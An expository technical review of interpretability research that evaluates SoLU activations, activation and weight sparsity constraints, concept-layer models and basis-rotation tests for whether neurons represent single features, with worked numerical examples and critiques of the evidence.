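Many transformers use GELU as the nonlinearity in their MLP layers. It is close to $x \cdot \operatorname{sigmoid}(1.7x)$, where the sigmoid acts as a gate between 0 and 1 and depends only on the neuron's own input. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with the softmax, which depends on every neuron in the layer:

$$\operatorname{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

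The gates now add up to one, so one gate can increase only if others decrease. For example, the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02). Each strong neuron keeps nearly half of its input, and each weak one keeps about 2%.

The output also depends on how a feature lines up with the neurons. A feature of strength 4 along the first neuron's axis gives the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), which SoLU turns into (3.79, 0, 0, 0). Rotating the feature by 45 degrees gives inputs of the same length, (2.83, 2.83, 0, 0), but SoLU turns them into (1.34, 1.34, 0, 0), which has a length of 1.89. The rotated feature therefore reaches the next layer at half the strength of the aligned one. Training can recover the strength by aligning the feature with a neuron or by enlarging the weights.

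SoLU is an activation function, so it adds no term to the loss. An entropy penalty raises the loss on every token whose activity is spread across many neurons, and its strength is adjustable. SoLU only weakens features that are spread out, so training favors aligning a feature with a neuron if a stronger signal would improve the predictions.

Like SoLU, an entropy penalty can shrink a feature's activations until they barely affect the entropy, without removing the feature. Suppose one feature lies along the third neuron, another is spread over the first two, and both are present, giving inputs of (1, 1, 4, 0) with a per-token entropy of 0.61 bits. SoLU turns these into (0.04, 0.04, 3.58, 0), which lowers the entropy to 0.004 bits, but the two small activations still carry the spread feature.

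The two methods differ when the spread feature occurs alone. SoLU shrinks (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but the per-token entropy is still 1 bit, so the shrinkage would not reduce an entropy penalty on this token.

### Rating 660 neurons

In preliminary experiments, SoLU on its own made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Larger models lost more performance. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU, which restored performance. They trained models with 1 to 64 layers, and every SoLU model with the extra LayerNorm performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. Most differences in loss were within about 0.01 nats, out of a total of 1.6 to 3 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). On separate tests, the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia, with no overall trend.

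Three authors then rated neurons from models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size they judged 60 random neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary one, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron they looked at about 20 passages on which it fired strongly, with stronger activations shaded in deeper red. After one or two minutes, they marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. For the SoLU models, they looked at the activations before the extra LayerNorm.

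In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this model's neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognize in two minutes, or that SoLU may work less well in very deep models.

"Softmax Linear Units" also reports ratings for 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. This model's share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between the ordinary model's and the SoLU model's, so the extra LayerNorm may account for part of the gain.

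With only 60 neurons per group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 9 percentage points if we treat the ratings as independent. Pooling the four smaller model sizes reduces this to about 4 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce their 25-point gain. At 64 layers, 25 neurons were interpretable instead of 20, a gain of about one standard error, so we can't conclude that SoLU still helped at that size. We also can't be confident that the benefit shrank, because the two gains differ by only about 1.6 standard errors. The result for LayerNorm alone is just as uncertain, because it is about 1.4 standard errors from the result for each of the other two models.

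The raters also disagreed about the ordinary models. Two found about 40% of the neurons interpretable and the third found about 20%, although all three gave about 60% for SoLU. Elhage and colleagues thought the third rater had been less willing to ignore small activations. That rater's agreement with the others on SoLU could mean that SoLU neurons really are more specific. But SoLU also shrinks weak activations at the point where the raters looked, so a strict rater would have had less to object to even if the weak activity still affected the model's predictions.

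Elhage and colleagues later added a warning about this test to their paper. The test shows whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly, and they had hoped this would predict whether the neuron is monosemantic in general. Further experiments made them less optimistic, especially about models designed to have monosemantic strong activations, and they now consider the test a poor guide for choosing architectures. The raters also saw few examples in which the supposed pattern occurred but the neuron did not fire, so a neuron that responds to only part of a category could have passed.

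The interpretations of some neurons have better support. In a one-layer model, multiplying a neuron's output weights by the final prediction matrix shows which next tokens the neuron makes more likely, apart from the effects of normalization. One neuron fired on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. It made mixed-case fragments typical of such strings more likely and common English words less likely. This effect fits the researchers' description of the neuron, which they based on its inputs.

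SoLU seems to have helped most in the early layers of larger models, where Elhage and colleagues had previously made almost no progress. They found three separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, none of which fired on the English word. These examples come from open-ended exploration, so we can't infer from them how common such neurons are.

### What the LayerNorm undoes

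LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\operatorname{LN}(v) = \frac{v - \bar v}{\sigma(v)}$$

Learned gains and offsets usually follow, but they don't affect the argument. If we multiply $v$ by a positive number $\alpha$, the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor, which cancels:

$$\operatorname{LN}(\alpha v) = \frac{\alpha v - \alpha\bar v}{\alpha\,\sigma(v)} = \operatorname{LN}(v)$$

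The softmax denominator $Z = \sum_j e^{x_j}$ is a single positive number for the whole layer. SoLU therefore multiplies the vector $x \cdot e^x$, computed entry by entry, by $\alpha = 1/Z$. LayerNorm cancels this factor:

$$\operatorname{LN}(\operatorname{SoLU}(x)) = \operatorname{LN}\!\left(\frac{x\cdot e^x}{Z}\right) = \operatorname{LN}(x\cdot e^x)$$

LayerNorm implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so they don't fully restore the scale of an extremely small vector. The larger models ran on several processors and applied both the softmax and the LayerNorm to blocks of neurons, so the identity holds within each block.

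The softmax denominator made a spread-out feature faint. With LayerNorm after it, the denominator changes the activations that researchers inspect but not the model's predictions. The table shows the result for a feature aligned with one neuron, a feature spread over two, and a token on which both kinds of feature occur.

| Input | After SoLU | Length | After LayerNorm | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
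| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.79 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | 0.52 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 4, 0) | (0.04, 0.04, 3.58, 0) | 3.58 | (−0.57, −0.57, 1.73, −0.60) | 2 |

After SoLU, the aligned feature's vector is about seven times as long as the spread feature's. LayerNorm then makes the two vectors the same length.

Some pressure towards alignment survives, because the exponential still amplifies large inputs more than small ones. An input of 4 is four times an input of 1, but after multiplication by $e^x$ it is 80 times as large. When both features are present, the aligned one also accounts for most of the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by. A later layer could detect the spread feature by subtracting the fourth neuron, which neither feature uses, from the first. The difference is 2 when the spread feature occurs alone, but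 0.03 when the aligned feature is also present.

Elhage and colleagues describe this possibility as two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate the layer whenever any are present. Features spread over several neurons have a large effect only when no aligned feature is present, because LayerNorm then amplifies the activity that SoLU suppressed.

Such a layer can hold more features than it has neurons. Four neurons can carry four aligned features, and each of the six pairs of neurons can carry a spread feature such as (1, 1, 0, 0). If one feature occurs at a time, the ten vectors after LayerNorm are all different and have the same length. A later neuron can pick out any one vector by projecting onto that vector's direction and using a negative bias to filter out the others. But before LayerNorm, each neuron's activation is 3.79 for its aligned feature and 0.37 for the three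 pairs it belongs to. A rater who looked at the strongest activations would find four monosemantic neurons and miss the six other features.

The calculation only shows that the weights could hide features in this way. To test whether they do, Elhage and colleagues collected examples at many activation levels, before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more examples didn't fit the neuron's apparent concept after LayerNorm than before, mainly among the weak activations.

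Elhage and colleagues looked more closely at one neuron, which responded to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One author sorted about 1,000 examples by whether they fitted this description. When the neuron was weakly active, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. They call the check informal because the author knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which came from after, but they considered the difference too striking to be the result of bias.

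A larger version of the calculation shows why unrelated examples would appear at weak activations. Suppose a neuron in a layer of 3,072 has its own feature, which gives it an input of 12 and every other neuron an input of zero. A second feature is spread over 100 neurons, including this one, and gives each an input of 1 and the rest zero. Before LayerNorm, the neuron's activation for the spread feature is less than 0.01% of its activation for its own feature. After LayerNorm, it is about 10%. This fits the left/right result, but LayerNorm would amplify faint noise in the same way. Sorting the examples doesn't show whether the model uses the weak activity.

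### Hidden features or repaired scale

Elhage and colleagues added the LayerNorm because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make the model easier to train. They later came to believe that at least part of the improvement came from hidden features. They argue that performance falls because SoLU discourages superposition, and returns when LayerNorm makes superposition possible again. They call this recovery "the first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons.

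But SoLU also creates a scaling problem. If all inputs to a layer of 3,072 neurons are near zero, as they may be early in training, the softmax multiplies each input by about 1/3,072. GELU would multiply it by about 1/2, so SoLU's outputs are roughly 1,500 times smaller. Gradients through the layer shrink as well. LayerNorm would correct the size of the outputs even if the model had no features in superposition.

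A similar normalization layer seems to help ordinary transformers too. *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) adds three normalization steps to each transformer layer, including a LayerNorm after the first matrix of the MLP. The modified models, with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, predicted text better than ordinary ones. The one with 1.3 billion parameters matched its ordinary counterpart 24% faster. Shleifer and colleagues attribute the ordinary models' weaker performance to gradients that were much larger in early layers than in later ones. Their headline results combine all three steps, so we can't tell from them how much the LayerNorm inside the MLP contributed.

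This complicates the claim that SoLU doesn't make predictions worse. The published loss curves compare models that have both SoLU and the extra LayerNorm with models that have neither. If the LayerNorm improves an ordinary model, that improvement may be offsetting harm from SoLU. Comparing SoLU plus LayerNorm with GELU plus LayerNorm would show the effect of SoLU itself.

Larger models lost more performance when they used SoLU without LayerNorm. Superposition could explain this if larger models rely on more features, but larger models were also deeper, and a problem with activation size could build up over many layers. Both explanations could be true, because LayerNorm corrects the average size of the activations, which helps training, and also rescales each token separately, which restores faint features spread across many neurons.

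An experiment could separate these effects by replacing the LayerNorm with multiplication by a single learned number shared across all tokens. This would correct the average scale but leave spread-out features weaker than aligned ones. If performance recovered fully, the model wouldn't need LayerNorm to amplify hidden features. If most of the performance loss remained, the token-by-token correction would matter, though it might help by improving training in some other way.

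A second experiment could remove the weak activations from a trained SoLU model and measure how much its predictions worsen. For such ablations, *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends also removing random components of matched size for comparison. A large drop in prediction quality would show that the model uses the weak activity, which the left/right check could not show.

Even then, weak activity that matters is not necessarily superposition, because two features can be spread over the same neurons and still be at right angles, like "dog" and "French" in the two-neuron example. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* defines features as superposed when their directions overlap and a single decoder of a specified kind can still read each one to within a stated error. Rating neurons tests neither condition. The identity proves that LayerNorm can bring back spread-out features, and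 the left/right neuron makes it likely that some unrelated activity passes through. The SoLU models may well contain hidden overlapping features too, but the experiment doesn't measure how many.

### Dictionaries and later designs

Sparse autoencoders trained on a SoLU model's activations before and after its LayerNorm could help estimate how many features remain spread over several neurons, but no such study seems to have been published. The closest evidence comes from Bricken and colleagues, who trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer ReLU model with 512 MLP neurons. They found features for base64 strings, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals, and Elhage and colleagues had found single neurons for all three in one-layer SoLU models. This suggests that at least some interpretable SoLU neurons represent features that an ordinary model also learns, and aren't artefacts of a quick rating.

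In the ReLU model, some features were far from aligned with any neuron. The direction for Arabic script had coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. SoLU may move some features like this onto their own neurons. But if we only find matches for SoLU's interpretable neurons, we learn nothing about the features that SoLU leaves spread across many neurons.

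The Arabic feature is also a reason for caution about the left/right check. 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script when the feature was strongly active, but only 25% were when it was barely active. Weak activations can be less specific even for a learned feature in a model without SoLU, so unrelated examples at low activations are not by themselves a sign that SoLU hid something.

Researchers continued to use SoLU models as test cases. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) used a six-layer SoLU model to develop an automatic method for explaining neurons, because the model's neurons were more likely to represent a single feature. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) counts the reliance on SoLU as a limitation, since few models use it, and adds that the method fails on more complex neurons in later layers.

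Anthropic's researchers meanwhile moved away from changing the architecture. Bricken and colleagues had expected that they could train a model without superposition if they accepted much worse predictions, and that such a model would still be useful for research. Their experiments with one active neuron at a time changed their minds, so they turned to extracting features after training. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes extracting interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model.

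Other researchers later designed models for interpretability using different constraints. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained so that most of their weights are zero. For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of each model, called a circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Allowing fewer nonzero weights made a model easier to interpret but less capable, while enlarging the model with the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both interpretability and capability. Making the weights sparser also made activations in the residual stream sparser. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights, using a language model to propose the contexts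 in which each weight matters.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a design in which each MLP unit has a fixed logical form, either "A and B" or "A and not B", so a reader knows in advance how the unit combines its two inputs. A few units were directly readable, but most of the inputs they combined were still polysemantic.

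## Language models trained with entropy, sparsity or decorrelation constraints

Besides using SoLU, researchers have tried penalizing a language model's activations directly or capping how many can be active. *Training for Interpretability*, the Substack essay whose author trained a model on children's stories, compares four such constraints on the same 6-layer transformer with a width of 384.

### Four constraints on one small model

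The first constraint penalizes each neuron's context entropy over a set of semantic categories. The second penalizes correlations between the activations of different neurons. The third is an L1 penalty, and the fourth keeps only the most active neurons in each layer and sets the rest to zero. All four act in the neuron basis. The author measured how much each constraint raised perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss in nats, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

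| Constraint (best or main setting) | Change in mean context entropy | Perplexity | Neurons rated monosemantic, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.8 | 5 |
| Context-entropy penalty | about −20% | about 20.3 | 7 |
| Decorrelation penalty | about +15% | about 21.3 | 4 |
| L1 penalty | about −5% | about 22.8 | not given |
| Top 10% of neurons | about −30% | about 20.5 | 9 |

The penalty directly targets context entropy, so the 20% fall in that score mainly shows that the optimization worked. The author also found that these neurons specialized more in broad categories than in single concepts. The penalty does not encourage finer specialization, because context entropy ignores differences within a category. With the penalty at a hundred times its best strength, perplexity rose sharply and context entropy got worse.

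The L1 penalty reduced the share of active neurons from about 85% to 60%, but it hurt performance the most of the four methods. The author describes the neurons that stayed active as quieter, not more specialized, which we would expect if the network lowered the penalty partly by shrinking activations.

Most surprisingly, the decorrelation penalty made neurons more polysemantic, even though it reduced correlations between them by about 40%. The author argues that neurons can be uncorrelated while each one mixes unrelated concepts. In the three-spokes example, the layer's two neurons are exactly uncorrelated, yet all three features interfere.

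A decorrelation penalty can also actively reward mixing. Suppose two features are each on for 10% of tokens, and both are on for 5%. With one feature per neuron, the neurons have a correlation of 0.44. If one neuron carries the sum of the features and the other carries their difference, the correlation is zero:

$$\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{x_2-x_1}{\sqrt2}\right) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x_2)-\operatorname{Var}(x_1)}{2} = 0$$

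Many concepts in text occur together, so this incentive could explain why context entropy rose instead of staying the same. But the author ran each setting only once, and a 15% change might not appear in a second run.

Keeping the top 10% of neurons gave the largest improvement, with a small downside. A hard cutoff also rules out one kind of displacement, because an activation of exactly zero can't contribute anything to the next layer. The hand ratings are consistent with the improvement, but the difference between 9 and 5 neurons out of 20 is only about 1.4 standard errors. The author rated each neuron from its ten strongest examples, so the ratings share the main weakness of the SoLU test.

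About 35% of the neurons in this model never fired on the validation data. Context entropy is undefined for these neurons, because their shares would be zero divided by zero. If the author's code counts them as 0 bits, they alone could lower the average by about 35%, which is more than the whole reported fall. If the code leaves them out, the fall comes from neurons that do fire. The essay's definition of the metric doesn't specify which. The author also worries that neurons that look dead might respond to unusual inputs.

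### Why a larger reconstruction error is ambiguous

The author's sparse autoencoders used fewer dictionary entries per token on the top-10% model, but had a larger error. Displacement could cause this if the surviving neurons still carry overlapping features, encoded in which combination of neurons survives. An autoencoder with few active entries might capture the most common combinations and miss the rest, which would appear as error.

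Pushing any sparse autoencoder harder towards sparsity produces fewer entries and a larger error, even if the model stays the same, so two models are comparable only at an equal number of entries. The essay reports mean squared error, which also depends on the scale of the activations. If the surviving activations are 1.5 times as large, the same relative error gives 2.25 times the squared error.

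Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the concepts are separate. If the autoencoder reads the neurons after the cutoff, its dictionary could consist of the neuron axes, with separate entries for positive and negative values. It would then rebuild every activation vector exactly, using one entry per active neuron, no matter how many concepts each neuron mixes. An error above zero means the autoencoder used fewer entries than there were active neurons or fitted the data poorly.

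The author plans to train a model and an autoencoder together, and would take a smaller error as a sign that the original problem was poor fit. But that experiment would change the model as well as the autoencoder. A more informative experiment would keep the trained models fixed, train several autoencoders on each, and compare the error as a share of the variance at equal numbers of entries.

### Keeping 64 coordinates of the residual stream

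Takahashi and colleagues apply a hard cutoff to larger models with up to 24 layers, trained on about 20 billion tokens of web text. After each constrained layer, the model keeps the 64 largest of the hidden state's 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates and sets the others to zero. This applies a nonlinearity to the individual coordinates of the residual stream, so the stream can no longer be rotated freely as it can in a standard transformer. The last two layers have no cutoff.

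In the first few layers, the entropy of a coordinate's activity over the vocabulary fell from about 9.4 in the ordinary model to between 6 and 7. Much of this fall could come from the cutoff itself, which leaves 64 of 1,024 coordinates active for each token, so that the average coordinate is active on one token in 16. A coordinate that responded equally to an arbitrary sixteenth of the vocabulary would have an entropy $\ln 16 = 2.8$ nats lower than one that responded equally to every word. The measured fall is about that size, assuming natural logarithms. A low value therefore shows that a coordinate responds to fewer words, but not that those words have anything in common.

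Takahashi and colleagues also tested whether single coordinates affect the output. They picked low-entropy coordinates, labelled each by its strongest tokens, and added a large constant to one at a time. Raising the "work" coordinate made the model continue "Once upon a time" with a story about a power plant and its engines. Raising the "number" coordinate produced little except number words. This is causal evidence that the labels describe something real, but it doesn't rule out that a coordinate carries more than one concept, because one that carries "work" and a second, rarer concept could produce the same story.

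They describe the benchmark losses as small, but in the 24-layer model with 1,024 coordinates, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 56% to 31%. Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. Perplexity on held-out text rose from 11.8 to 15.0. Some other scores fell little or not at all, including one on predicting a passage's last word.

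The unconstrained layers are the obvious place to look for displaced features, and entropy rises sharply in the last two layers. In an 8-layer version, applying the cutoff everywhere raised perplexity from 14.7 to 19.4, while leaving two layers unconstrained raised it only to 16.1. As with SoLU's extra LayerNorm, exempting part of the network from the constraint recovers much of the lost performance. But entropy may rise near the output simply because ranking 32,000 possible tokens takes more than 64 active numbers. Ordinary models also become less selective towards the output, though more gradually.

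### SAFR: spreading tokens over directions

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *SAFR*, penalize overlap between the tokens of a text. The method, whose name stands for superposition-aware feature regularization, uses a learned mask to identify the tokens that matter for a classification. For token $i$ with activation vector $h_i$, the overlap with the other tokens is

$$P_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert}\cdot h_j\right)^2$$

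One loss term discourages this overlap for important tokens. A second term encourages overlap between tokens that attend strongly to each other, so that the model can still represent how they interact.

The penalty's formula does not refer to individual neurons, although Chang and colleagues describe the result as a redistribution of neurons. It consists of dot products, so rotating the activations leaves it unchanged. The formula normalizes only $h_i$, so making every vector ten times shorter reduces $P_i$ by a factor of 100. The penalty is closer to a measure of geometric overlap than neuron entropy is, but it compares the tokens in one text, not the concepts the network has learned.

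They tested a one-layer transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Their score for interpretability relies on a token's "capacity", its own share of the squared overlaps:

$$C_i = \frac{(h_i\cdot h_i)^2}{\sum_j (h_i\cdot h_j)^2}$$

One experiment deleted the 30% of tokens with the highest capacity and measured how far accuracy fell. A large fall means that capacity identifies the words the model's decision depends on.

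| | SST-2 (sentences) | IMDB (whole reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary model | 70.2% | 80.1% |
| Accuracy, SAFR | 73.0% | 78.5% |
| Fall after deletion, ordinary model | 4.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Fall after deletion, mask without the two loss terms | 8.1 points | 4.9 points |
| Fall after deletion, SAFR | 17.2 points | 28.5 points |

The penalties make capacity a better guide to important words, and deleting random words from the same models did far less damage than deleting words chosen by capacity. But capacity can rise without any separation between tokens. If two tokens' vectors point in the same direction and one is ten times as long as the other, the token with the longer vector has a capacity of 0.99. The deletion test also can't show whether a neuron responds to one concept or several.

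None of these three works tests for displacement. One could test for it by choosing a list of concepts in advance and measuring how well each can be read from the constrained layers, the unconstrained layers and the attention outputs, with and without the constraint. If concepts became harder to separate outside the constrained layers as the neuron scores improved, that would be evidence of displacement.

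### Making the weights sparse

The benefit of any such training also depends on how sparse ordinary neurons already are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons in ordinary models are as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. Those neurons may also serve other tasks, so this result doesn't show that they are monosemantic. But because ordinary models can also have small circuits, finding them in a specially trained model is weak evidence that the training worked, unless the comparison includes an ordinary model.

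The 16-fold reduction in circuit size that *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports does come from such a comparison. The paper's training method restricts weights more than activations. After each training step, it zeroes all but the largest entries of each weight matrix, until only about one weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. It also keeps only a quarter of the activations at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes.

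Constraining the number of nonzero weights fixes the basis of the residual stream, which weight decay can't do. Suppose a neuron reads one channel of the stream with a weight of 1. If we rotate that channel and another by 45 degrees, the neuron must read both, with weights of 0.71 and ±0.71. The sum of the squared weights, which weight decay penalizes, is still 1, but the number of connections has doubled. After a typical rotation of all 2,048 channels, the neuron would need 2,048 connections. Rescaling the weights doesn't reduce the count, because a small nonzero weight counts as much as a large one.

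The models also use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, whose subtraction of the mean would turn zeros into nonzero values.

The researchers also searched for the smallest circuit that could still do each of 20 simple Python coding tasks when they froze everything else at its average activation. Removing a task's circuit from the full model seriously hurt performance on that task. The circuit that decides whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark needs only two MLP neurons and one attention head, and the researchers could trace all nine of its connections.

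Leftover information can show up in several places:

- **Other connections.** The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. The other 32 show where to look for further roles.
- **Shared nodes.** In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work, though much less than in ordinary models.
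- **Sign and strength.** One node is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. We can call this one feature, "quote type", or two features in opposite directions, which Elhage and colleagues' test would count as superposition. Another node distinguishes three levels of bracket nesting by its strength.
- **A separate table.** A dense matrix stores which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to. Its contents have a known meaning, but they are outside the circuits.

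The paper also contains a rare direct check for hidden superposition. In the bracket-counting circuit, two attention layers write to the same channel. The researchers wanted to remove the second layer and enlarge the first layer's output to compensate, but they warn that such rescaling can hide superposition. So they replaced the second layer's output on that channel with a linear function of the first layer's. This raised the loss by 0.0007 nats, while deleting the output raised it by 0.004. The second layer's output was therefore mostly redundant, although about a sixth of the effect of deleting it remains unexplained.

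Some activation sparsity improved the balance between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse. This counts against the idea that lower per-token entropy is always better. The models in this work also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike those in the dense models used for comparison. The unexplained weights might also involve mixed features.

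### A concept layer with a residual

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, fix the directions by labelling them. They trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that predicts masked tokens, on text that an automatic system had annotated with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the output matrix, a concept module splits the hidden state $h$ into three parts:

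$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is a weighted sum of the learned directions of the labelled concepts. The second, $\hat u$, is a similar sum over about three times as many concepts learned without labels. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is the remainder. Because the output matrix is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

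The equation is exact because $\varepsilon$ is defined as $h - \hat k - \hat u$, so it would hold even if $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ were meaningless. Training encourages the model to use the concepts. One loss term teaches it to detect the labelled concepts, another makes $\hat u$ account for the rest of $h$, and a third discourages correlation between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$. Training also drops the residual $\varepsilon$ at random so that the model can't depend on it too heavily.

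This design makes leftover information measurable. Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute contributions of the labelled concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the residual to each token's score, and find that the concepts account for 87.6% of the total. That figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so it isn't the share a person can read. Absolute values can also understate the residual's effect when the concepts' contributions cancel. If the labelled concepts contribute +10, the unlabelled ones −9 and the residual +1, the concepts' share is 95%, but the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

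Removing the residual would bring the share to 100% by construction, but removing it in a smaller trial reduced capability enough that they kept it. The residual therefore carries information the model needs. Here we can read its contribution to every prediction, whereas with SoLU we could only infer such a channel from weak activations.

The split between labelled and unlabelled concepts was less stable. The penalty on correlation between them stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the two parts had come to carry overlapping information, and attribute this to heavier masking combined with less use of the correct labels during training. The penalty measures only linear dependence, so the two parts could still depend on each other nonlinearly even if it were low.

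They also tested the concepts by adding a concept's direction to the hidden states. In a late pretraining checkpoint, this brought the intended concept into the text more strongly than a written prompt did, but made the text less fluent. For roughly a third of the concepts, the module's detector did not respond at any steering strength. They traced this to training without such interventions, and added them in a later stage.

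The loss in performance looks modest. After further training, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

Concepts in the module can overlap, although Madsen and colleagues write that it "sidesteps superposition by construction" because each concept has its own learned direction. The hidden state has about 4,000 dimensions, judging by the savings they report from compressing the unlabelled directions, so the 33,000 labelled directions can't all be at right angles. The compression also confines roughly 100,000 unlabelled directions to 256 dimensions, where two random directions typically overlap by about 0.06. By Elhage and colleagues' test, both sets are in superposition. The module usefully lists the overlapping directions and how strongly it uses each one, but strengthening one concept can still affect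 tokens associated with another.

The module also takes only the final hidden state as input. The transformer layers before it are dense, and their neurons can mix features as much as those in an ordinary model. The decomposition therefore shows which concepts contributed to a prediction, but not how the earlier layers computed them.

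## Rotating trained networks to see whether the neuron basis matters

We can also test whether ordinary training, with no penalty or cap on activity, already favours the neuron axes. We rotate one layer's activations in a trained network and check whether the new axes are as easy to interpret as the neurons. If we undo the rotation before the next layer, the network's output stays the same, so the rotated activations contain the same information. This also works in an MLP layer if we rotate after the nonlinearity. If the neurons are easier to interpret than the rotated axes, something about the architecture or the training favours them.

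The test can't show how many features overlap, because a rotation preserves the angles between features. Suppose one layer has one feature on each of its 100 neurons, and another has two on each, as in the Python-and-romance example. After a random rotation, every axis in either layer is a mixture of all 100 neurons. Both layers become much harder to read, so the loss of readability shows that features line up with neurons, but not that each neuron has only one.

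### Concept detectors in an image network

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, ran this test on AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, in a version trained to classify scenes such as kitchens and coasts. They assembled a dataset of images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, they marked the image regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. They compared the marked region $M$ with the labelled region $L$ of each concept, adding up the areas over the dataset:

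$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}$$

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this score was above 0.04. The layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

A random rotation reduced that number by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it by less. This contradicts an earlier claim that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units. The large drop makes sense because each rotated axis is a weighted sum of all 256 units, with typical weights of about 1/16, so a concept that had its own unit typically contributes only about 6% of its strength to any one new axis.

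In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also checked whether a network could learn from the rotated layer. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated axes. They repeated the rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and interpretability fell in both networks.

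However, the detector threshold is low. If a unit marks as many pixels as the concept covers, a score of 0.04 requires only about 8% of the marked pixels to show the concept. A unit that responds to several concepts can therefore pass, and it still counts only once. The 80% drop is strong evidence that the units are special directions, but little evidence about whether they are monosemantic.

Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's activations across a batch of images, weakened the alignment. It significantly reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspect that it makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. In a variant of AlexNet, tripling the width of the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more distinct detectors at similar accuracy, but widening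 it further to 1,024 or 2,048 did not add significantly more. This partly resembles Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, where wider layers had more monosemantic neurons.

### Outliers in the residual stream

AlexNet applies a nonlinearity to each unit, so its features may align with the units. A transformer's residual stream has no such nonlinearity, yet some of its coordinates, called outlier channels, can have values up to 20 times as large as any other coordinate. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated why by training a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in about 131,000 tokens of test text.

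To avoid relying on a threshold, they measured kurtosis, which indicates how heavy the tails of a distribution are. They treated the $d$ coordinates of one activation vector as a sample, with mean $\bar a$:

$$K(a) = \frac{\frac1d\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\right)^2}$$

A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. If half of the 1,280 coordinates are at 1 and half at −1, the kurtosis is 1. If only one coordinate is nonzero, the kurtosis is about 1,278.

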